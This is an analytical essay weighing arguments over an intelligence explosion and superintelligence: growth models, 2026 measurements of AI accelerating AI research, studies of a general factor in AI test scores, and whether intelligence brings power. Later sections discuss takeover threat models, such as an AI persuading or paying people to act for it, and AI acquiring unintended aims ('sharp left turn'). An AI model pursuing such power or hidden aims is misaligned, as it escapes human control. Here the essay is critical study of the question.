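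This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an isolated genius, but developers train AI models on a large part of what civilisation has written down and run them inside companies that already have data centres, engineers and suppliers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that a company whose AI matched a top human researcher could also run thousands or millions of copies of it. He thinks that today's biggest advances may depend on fewer than a hundred such researchers.

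The island objection still applies when the civilisation has to supply something physical. A million AI researchers, for example, would have to share the available chips. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the computing his company had in 2026 depended on decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry was short of it.

### Chollet's essay

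François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, developed the point about civilisation in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from misunderstanding both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave.

In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of his argument. Chollet held that intelligence is always adapted to a situation, so general intelligence does not exist. He saw the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He argued that the environment currently limits what people can do more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a better brain would bring little benefit by itself.

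Chollet's essay annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, although he found some of its criticism valuable. According to Aaronson, Chollet appealed to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen problems. Aaronson considered this trivial, because the problems that people and machines actually face are not random, and a method can do well by exploiting their regularities. Chollet also argued that extremely intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

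Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He pointed out that human brains work much better than those of other primates in a very wide range of environments, including many that evolution never prepared them for. A mind adapted to one situation can therefore still be useful in others. Good's argument depends on machines getting better at designing machines, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity.

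Modern AI development has weakened Chollet's case about the environment too. Developers can change a model's surroundings as well as the model, by giving it a search engine, a place to run code or thousands of automatically graded exercises. The training data also contains much of what he thought of as stored in civilisation. He also argued, in Aaronson's summary, that recursive self-improvement is impossible because people do not recursively improve themselves. But AI developers can redesign a model and copy a trained one, which people cannot do with brains.

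Chollet took a more moderate position in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. He denied that the result is normally an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. For example, scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, but he does not think scientific progress is exponential.

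Science is a much better analogy than a brain surgeon or a castaway, because it has a long history and builds on its own results. One important difference from automated AI research is that science has improved its instruments much faster than it has improved its scientists.

### Harder ideas and slower parts

Thorstad sets aside the nature of minds and grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence. He asks whether their intelligence would then grow fast enough to produce an explosion.

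He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s the US regulator approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Even to keep Moore's law going, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

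Thorstad thinks this problem would also affect AI systems that do research. He concedes that part of it comes from the growing amount a scientist has to learn, which would hinder a machine less. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, since each discovery leaves fewer to find, however intelligent the researcher.

The claim that ideas get harder to find is well supported, but progress slows only if research effort fails to keep up. Chip companies kept Moore's law going for decades by hiring more people and spending more money. With AI researchers, each improvement could increase the research effort, because the same chips could then run more researchers or better ones. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the difficulty or the effort will grow faster.

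Bottlenecks can stop growth even when ideas are plentiful. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI eliminates nine of them. The project still takes an hour, so it can become at most ten times faster. If AI instead does those nine hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 hours, which is only about a fivefold speedup. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He expects bottlenecks in mining, supplying power and building chip factories, which nobody is likely to make thousands of times faster overnight. He adds that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

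A developer can get around some bottlenecks by doing the work differently. An AI company that is short of computing power can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully, whereas the example of the ten-hour project assumes that nothing can replace the last hour. Thorstad's argument works only if at least one important step is both slow and unavoidable. Chip manufacturing is plausibly such a step, though an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone might make some progress before it needed more chips.

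Thorstad also doubts that computers' intelligence grows in proportion to their speed. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear growth in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

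The choice of scale affects this result. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. When a rating rises linearly, the odds therefore rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure. He can fairly reply that nobody has shown that these odds measure intelligence or the ability to design AI.

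His warning about extending growth curves uses the example of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola, the same kind of curve that fits Kurzweil's milestones, to the history of world population. On this curve, the population doubles each time the number of years left until 13 November 2026 halves, so it becomes infinite on that date. The formula gave almost 7 billion people for 2000, fairly close to the real 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gave over 26 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Birth rates had been falling for decades, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

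The example shows that a hyperbolic trend can fit well for centuries and then fail. It is less informative about AI, because almost every growth process levels off somewhere and the level matters. There would be no explosion if machine intelligence stopped growing at twice the human level, but a limit of a thousand times the human level would be little reassurance.

### Two defences of fast growth

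Thorstad examines two philosophers who gave reasons for expecting sustained growth. In 2010 David Chalmers proposed that whenever designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems increases in the same proportion. To support this, he compared Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, with an average person. Chalmers thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

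As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It cannot show that the same proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also switches between discussing intelligence and discussing the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have done his work. If Turing produced a computer where others produced nothing, perhaps his design ability was more than a little above average.

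Bostrom offered a more explicit model:

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so the growth rate is proportional to I² and intelligence grows hyperbolically.

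He took this assumption from the history of computing. If systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad replies that hardware capacity is not intelligence, and that the effort rose 18-fold.

The 18-fold figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests, because it measures effort per doubling, while recalcitrance means effort per unit. A transistor count that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 grows about three-million-fold, so the last doubling adds far more transistors than the first. The effort needed for each extra transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold over the period, almost as fast as Bostrom's model assumes. Thorstad's other reply, that transistor counts don't measure how intelligence grows, is much harder to answer.

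Bostrom's remaining reasons are suggestive at best. He thought developers could quickly improve the first emulated brain, or give an AI the contents of the Library of Congress or more hardware. Thorstad finds these developments plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggested that one clever piece of software might be enough, or that progress might accelerate once an AI's general reasoning became good enough to work on itself. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the conclusion.

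### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses a calculation to address how hard it is to design a mind. He supposes that people have built an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that made it, and that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence.

Let the team's intelligence be 1 and the AI's be 2. The AI can solve a design problem twice as difficult as the one the team solved. Because difficulty grows as the square of the machine's intelligence, the AI's successor is better by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and reaches 2.83. That successor is 1.41 times as capable as its designer, so it improves on itself by the square root of 1.41, or 1.19, and the next machine reaches 3.36. The gains keep shrinking, from 41 percent to 19 percent to 9 percent, and the series levels off at 4, which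 is four times the team's intelligence and twice the first AI's.

If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power k, each machine's intelligence is twice that of its designer raised to the power 1/k. The result depends almost entirely on k, and the table shows it for different values.

| Exponent k | First four machines (makers = 1) | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |
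| 1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | None |
| 0.8 | 2, 4.8, 14, 54 | None |
| 0.5 | 2, 8, 128, 32,768 | None |

At an exponent of 1, intelligence doubles with every generation. Below 1, each generation improves by a larger factor than the last, so intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Naam concluded that a takeoff requires an exponent of 1 or very close to it. But at 1.1 the final level is about 2,000 times that of the makers, which most people would call superintelligence even though the growth eventually stops.

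His ceiling also depends on giving every machine a single project of the same length. A machine stuck at level 4 could work for twice as long, or the company could run twice as many copies. Suppose instead that research adds up over time, that reaching intelligence I takes a total effort of Iᵏ, and that the machines supply effort at a rate proportional to I. With suitable units, the growth rate is then

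dI/dt = I²⁻ᵏ / k

With Naam's exponent of 2, the right-hand side is constant, so intelligence grows at a steady rate. It grows exponentially when k is 1 and explodes when k is less than 1. The dividing line is the same as before, but above it the machines keep improving, only more slowly.

Naam got his exponent from chemistry. Chemists cannot solve the exact equations for systems with more than a few electrons, so they use approximations. The time taken by the fastest of these grows as the square of the system's size. Naam applied the same exponent to the design of minds "by analogy". The analogy is poor, because nothing connects the number of particles in a simulation with the intelligence of an AI. He did make the calculation conditional, but no evidence supports the exponent that produces his reassuring answer.

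Moore's law gives a very different value. As transistor counts grew about three-million-fold, the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2. If chips had done all the research, and done it in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have exploded. Naam's example of Intel is good evidence about a design loop that includes people. He describes the company as a superhuman intelligence made up of tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores, which uses its chips to design better chips. Although the chips kept improving, the time between doublings stayed roughly constant, because people did the essential part of the work and did not double in number or ability every two years.

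For AI software, researchers usually report the inverse of the exponent, 1/k, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires a value above 1. In 2025 Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. In Naam's terms, k lies between about 0.3 and 2.5, with 0.83 in the middle. Their best guess narrowly meets the condition for an explosion, but the range covers almost every outcome in the table.

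They also concluded that an explosion in software alone would probably produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, but was unlikely to produce more than ten. Other estimates give the speed of progress after automation rather than an exponent. According to Transformer, one set of interviews with AI researchers suggested that progress might become two to twenty times as fast.

Researchers have not settled the shape of the curve since then. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI inside Google DeepMind's roadmap to superintelligence* summarises a 2026 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers considered both hyperbolic growth and an S-curve possible. Even fully automated researchers would have to run experiments and wait for physical results, which would limit how fast improvements could build on one another.

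### What AI companies have measured

By 2026 AI companies could compare these predictions with their own experience. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and in a survey of 130 employees the typical answer was that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic warned that such figures probably exaggerate the gain, because more code is not necessarily better code.

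*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. One would expect this uneven pattern if bottlenecks matter, with people still doing whatever the agents cannot.

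Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. The article also reports that AI wrote over 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person's contribution.

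The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only a few months of data, such a modest acceleration would be hard to distinguish from chance. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the same month that the industry was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". The statements are compatible because Brin was talking about researchers and models working together, while Pichai was talking about AI that needs no researchers.

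Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in a November interview with the Financial Times. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports his view that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the company's models. *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) adds that he credited it with the faster pace of new releases. The company had released more models since the October report, so he may have seen evidence that was not available when the report was written. But he was also promoting those models, and an executive's explanation of success is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

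The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes the results, which METR published on November 5. Until October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests. After that they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

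Faster progress isn't necessarily due to AI, since a company can also hire people or buy chips. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the speed-up, but the public version omits the supporting evidence. Its staff guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, a figure they described as very uncertain. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and answers that a program can check, so progress on vaguer research may have been slower.

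In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project calculated what METR's figures would imply. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI supplies 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The group based its new forecasts on this estimate, which put Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion.

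Comparing this estimate with the others suggests how much the bottlenecks slow progress. Engineers who add eight times as much code and feel four times as productive have raised the company's overall rate of progress by a factor of less than two. But even 1.7 is higher than some researchers expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

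Cotra (2026) compared the study's results with Anthropic's safety policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but did not take part in the study. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, where the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

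Good's critics dispute the condition about compounding. A company that permanently progresses 1.7 times as fast gets to the same place sooner, but there is no explosion unless that factor keeps rising as the models improve. METR thinks that AI's contribution did grow between late 2025 and October 2026, as it would if Good were right. According to Zvi, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Outsiders therefore have a rough estimate of the speed-up at one company over about a year, which is too little to tell whether the exponent is above or below 1.

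## Ranking mice, people and machines on one scale of intelligence

Many writers expect that people would lose control if AI systems kept designing better ones until they far surpassed humans, and they argue for this by analogy with how people treat animals. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Mice cannot stop people from ploughing up their nests or breeding them for laboratories, so people presumably could not stop a machine that far above them.

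Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares people facing much more intelligent machines to gorillas facing humans. He calls the question of whether people could keep their supremacy over such machines the "gorilla problem". Campanella (2024) explains that the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. The Cato Institute's review of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* quotes his view that gorillas have no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

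Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we will have to keep power forever over systems more powerful than ourselves. The argument usually assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, that it extends far beyond the human level, and that more of it brings power over those with less; whether a machine would want power is a separate dispute.

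### Kelly's objection to the ladder

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he complains that Bostrom draws intelligence as a line from small animals to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels. Anyone who pictures it this way can easily imagine intelligence increasing beyond the level of a genius.

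Kelly compares the line to the old ladder of evolution, in which reptiles stand above fish and mammals above reptiles. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because every living species comes from the same three billion years of successful reproduction. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, which nobody can do. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

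Kelly is right that no complete ranking exists, but the mouse comparison doesn't need one. One creature outclasses another if it is better at everything that matters in a conflict between them. A squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't help it against someone who wants to cut down its tree. Kelly's examples show that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but a person and a squirrel can be ranked in this sense.

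Russell agrees with Kelly about the scale and calls it "completely inapplicable" to AI. A search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI overtakes people. But he thinks that by the time AI systems can do everything we can, they will almost certainly be far ahead in many areas, because computers are faster and can store and take in much more. The gorilla problem would then arise even without a single scale of intelligence.

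Chalmers also tried to make the argument without a single scale of intelligence. He replaced intelligence with two more specific capacities. The first, such as programming ability, must help a system create successors that have more of it. The second, such as skill at science, must be something people care about and must increase when the first does. He conceded that abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines, which researchers can now check in existing machines.

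### Do AI test scores reduce to one factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, lay behind all the scores. To look for such a factor, researchers give many test-takers the same tests and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If there are K tests, and every pair of them has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for a fraction

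(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the total variance. With twelve unrelated tests the fraction is one twelfth, and with twelve perfectly correlated ones it is 1.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in studies of people. They suspected that the figure was somewhat inflated, because the tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed newer models. The methods differ, so the percentages in the table are only roughly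 comparable.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance from the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting settings separately | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Not every study finds a single factor. An early one by Burnell and colleagues, described by Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, identified three in a sample of 29 models. The result also depends on the choice of tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models on eight tests of safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. One factor explained only 47 percent of the variance, and strictness in refusing had almost no correlation with truthfulness. So the method does not automatically produce the dominant factor found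 in tests of ability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI went further and put models on a common scale. No single test can do this for long, because a test that was hard for the models of 2020 is too easy for those of 2026, and few developers run old models on new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked many tests through the models that had been scored on more than one of them. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index drew on 41 tests by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

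The statistics come from educational testing, where they let examiners compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope determines how sharply the test separates models near that point. For example, the tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI have about the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, and then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

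Epoch AI's index is useful for following progress, but it can't support the mouse comparison. Its *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a value means nothing by itself. The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another. Mice can't take any of the tests, so the index can't measure how far people are above mice or show what an equal distance above people would be.

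The index also does not prove that ability is one quantity, because its formula gives every model a single number regardless of how well that number fits. Researchers have to check the fit separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did so and found that one component accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at using computers to carry out tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author noticed that this description fitted Anthropic's Claude models.

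### What a common factor does not prove

Krakauer distinguishes a statistical *g*, which summarises correlations between test scores, from a causal *g*, a real capacity that produces them. Psychologists have argued about causal *g* for a century. One alternative explanation is that each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because different tests share some of them.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which AI test scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at everything, so making a model better at programming would also make it better at biology and persuasion, as Chalmers's argument requires. In the "contingent" world, which is the simpler explanation, developers improve each ability separately because customers want them all, and someone would have to pay for each improvement. Claude's pattern of scores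 is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

Time can also produce a common factor. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and shoe size correlate strongly, but only because all three increase with age. Newer AI models similarly tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests and warned that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share of the tests' shared variance from 75 to 60 percent, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Krakauer's figure fell from 90 to 77 percent. Models released at about the same time therefore still differ in some general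 way, but less than the unadjusted figures suggest.

Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on tests of paid professional work from its scores on the other tests. A single average predicted 77 percent of the variation, and three factors predicted 81 percent. With the best-fitting statistical methods, the extra factors helped only a little.

The most serious limitation of these studies is that they compare models with one another and not with people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do some things superbly and fail at others that people find easy. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* quotes him contrasting these systems with the human brain, whose abilities he described as "all highly correlated". His contrast seems to contradict the finding that abilities correlate even more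 strongly in AI than in people.

A single number can rank AI models quite well and still be a poor guide to how any of them compares with a human. Suppose every model is better at mathematics than at reading clocks, and each new model improves at both. The models' scores on the two tasks will correlate almost perfectly, yet every model will look lopsided beside a person. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this pattern. The models had similar relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. Language and memory for facts were among their strongest abilities, while planning actions and understanding that hidden objects still exist were among their weakest.

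### Brilliant at mathematics, unreliable with coffee mugs

By 2026 the gap between AI models' strongest and weakest abilities had become very wide. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best models of 2025 answered 93 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while expert checkers scored 81 percent. But on a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right half the time, while people were right 90 percent of the time.

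Newer models still have such weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt. When passing required consistent success across a group of closely related tasks, the same models passed only 86 percent of the groups on average. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

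The same Google DeepMind team contrasts these mistakes with AI's results in mathematics. It cites verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the original Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had been unable to prove without it since 1859. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Zvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) but complains that the model also has extreme difficulty working out what its user wants.

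This is the uneven progress that both Kelly and Russell described. Kelly also predicted that no one system will do everything better than we do, because even after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The progress counts against that prediction, but does not refute it, since one language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, which is far more than any single machine of the industrial age could do.

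### Is there room above us?

Even if people agreed on how to measure intelligence, it might not extend far beyond the human level. Kelly asks why we should not already be at the maximum, or close to it. In his Idle Words talk, Ceglowski suggests that human intelligence could be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might suffer from crippling despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

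In *Intelligence as information processing*, Gershenson (2021) makes the sensible biological argument that natural selection favours intelligence only up to a point, because intelligence is not always useful enough to outweigh its drawbacks. A human brain has to run on the energy in food and fit through the birth canal. These limits explain why evolution stopped where it did. They give little reason to think that engineers must stop there too, because they do not apply to a data centre, which can use as much electricity as a city.

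Ceglowski uses his joke about a despairing machine to make the serious point that we don't know what else changes when intelligence increases. But he offers no evidence for the trade-off, and elsewhere in the talk he accepts that there is no reason to think people are near a natural limit of intelligence. He guesses that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as a person.

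Krakauer removed the general factor from models' scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average can't show whether models give up one ability to gain another, though the result looks like better evidence of trade-offs. The general factor was almost exactly an equal-weighted average of the five scores. What remains after subtracting an average must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the correlations average about −0.25.

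Chalmers thought it implausible that people happen to be at the limit of intelligence, and AI's results in mathematics and chess show that we are not at the limit in those fields. We may be at the limit in some others. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could beat that child. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day six months from now, because tiny disturbances grow too fast. The claim that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice is therefore stronger than the claim that it would be beyond us, and no one has yet found a way to measure the distance. Chalmers noted that a series of improvements might add up to superintelligence on one scale and fall short on another, such as a logarithmic one.

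### Hawking's cat and the emus

Ceglowski's best-known examples concern power. In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking tries to get his cat into a carrier. Ceglowski argues that Hawking could study feline psychology for his whole career and still fail if the cat did not want to go. He chose Hawking because he was paralysed, and an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to talk people into doing things. In another example, Einstein could use his arms to force the cat in, but his intelligence would hardly help him, and he might still fail.

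Most cats that need to see a vet do get there. Their owners use food, a towel or a second person, and a vet can supply a sedative. Hawking could have asked one of his assistants to take a cat for him. People also decide where pet cats live, what they eat and whether they can breed, and cats get their way mainly when their owners don't care enough to insist.

The example is also weak because Hawking and his cat had no common language, whereas language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and talk to people all day. An AI without a body could persuade or pay people to act for it. Ceglowski anticipates this objection by suggesting that a mind far above ours might be unable to think like a human, just as we can't think like a cat. Zvi's complaint about Astra gives this some support, since the model was better at solving hard problems than at understanding the people who set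 them. But a model that sometimes misreads people still understands them far better than Hawking could understand a cat.

In the 1930s, Australian farmers wanted to get rid of emus. Ceglowski writes that army units with machine guns on trucks lost to the birds, which scattered and avoided pitched battles. The force the army sent in 1932 was actually a major and two soldiers with two machine guns, and the government withdrew them after a few weeks. It later paid bounties instead, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. Settlers had already wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the previous century. The mainland emus survived a small, cheap campaign to protect wheat. Australians would have sent a larger force if they had thought their own survival depended on it.

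Sceptics could find better examples among smaller animals. Mosquitoes that carry malaria still cause hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, although people have fought them for more than a century. Chalmers's own example, the mouse, is another case. People do as they like with laboratory mice but have never cleared a large city of wild ones. They have cleared some islands, including South Georgia, where helicopters dropped poison over all the land that rats and mice could live on. Greater intelligence therefore does not guarantee control over creatures that are numerous, well hidden and quick to breed. But people are large, conspicuous and slow to breed, so we are more like gorillas than mosquitoes in these respects.

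One problem with the gorilla comparison is that intelligence was only part of what gave people power. Human brains have been about their present size for at least 100,000 years, and for most of that time people were no great threat to gorillas. They became one through farms, guns, chainsaws and a population of billions, which they acquired by cooperating and passing on what they learned. A lone person without tools would still lose a fight with a gorilla. AI systems would need less time to gain power, because they start with much of what people have written down. But they rely on people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines, whereas humans never relied on gorillas for food or shelter. This gives people leverage that gorillas never had, for as long as people do this work themselves.

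## Human evolution as a precedent for training AI

People began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, long after their brains had reached their present size. Civilisation appeared almost at once compared with the billions of years natural selection took to produce humans. Some writers on AI risk treat this history as a precedent. They argue that since natural selection produced a mind whose abilities suddenly increased, training an AI system might produce one too.

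They also infer from what people turned out to want that an AI system might come out of training with aims its developers never intended. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms pass on their genes, but hardly anyone lives for that purpose. People eat ice cream until it makes them ill, and use contraception to have sex without having children. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rely on this comparison between evolution and training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

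### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods that had kept its aims acceptable stop working. The term does not cover fast progress alone.

The comparison with evolution depends on a two-level picture, which *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes and criticises. Natural selection shaped the genome, and the genome set up a brain that learns. Similarly, AI developers run gradient descent, and the network it produces might also contain a process that learns and plans. Human learning overtook natural selection, since people invented more in a few thousand years than natural selection could have produced in millions. The process inside an AI might likewise gain abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them.

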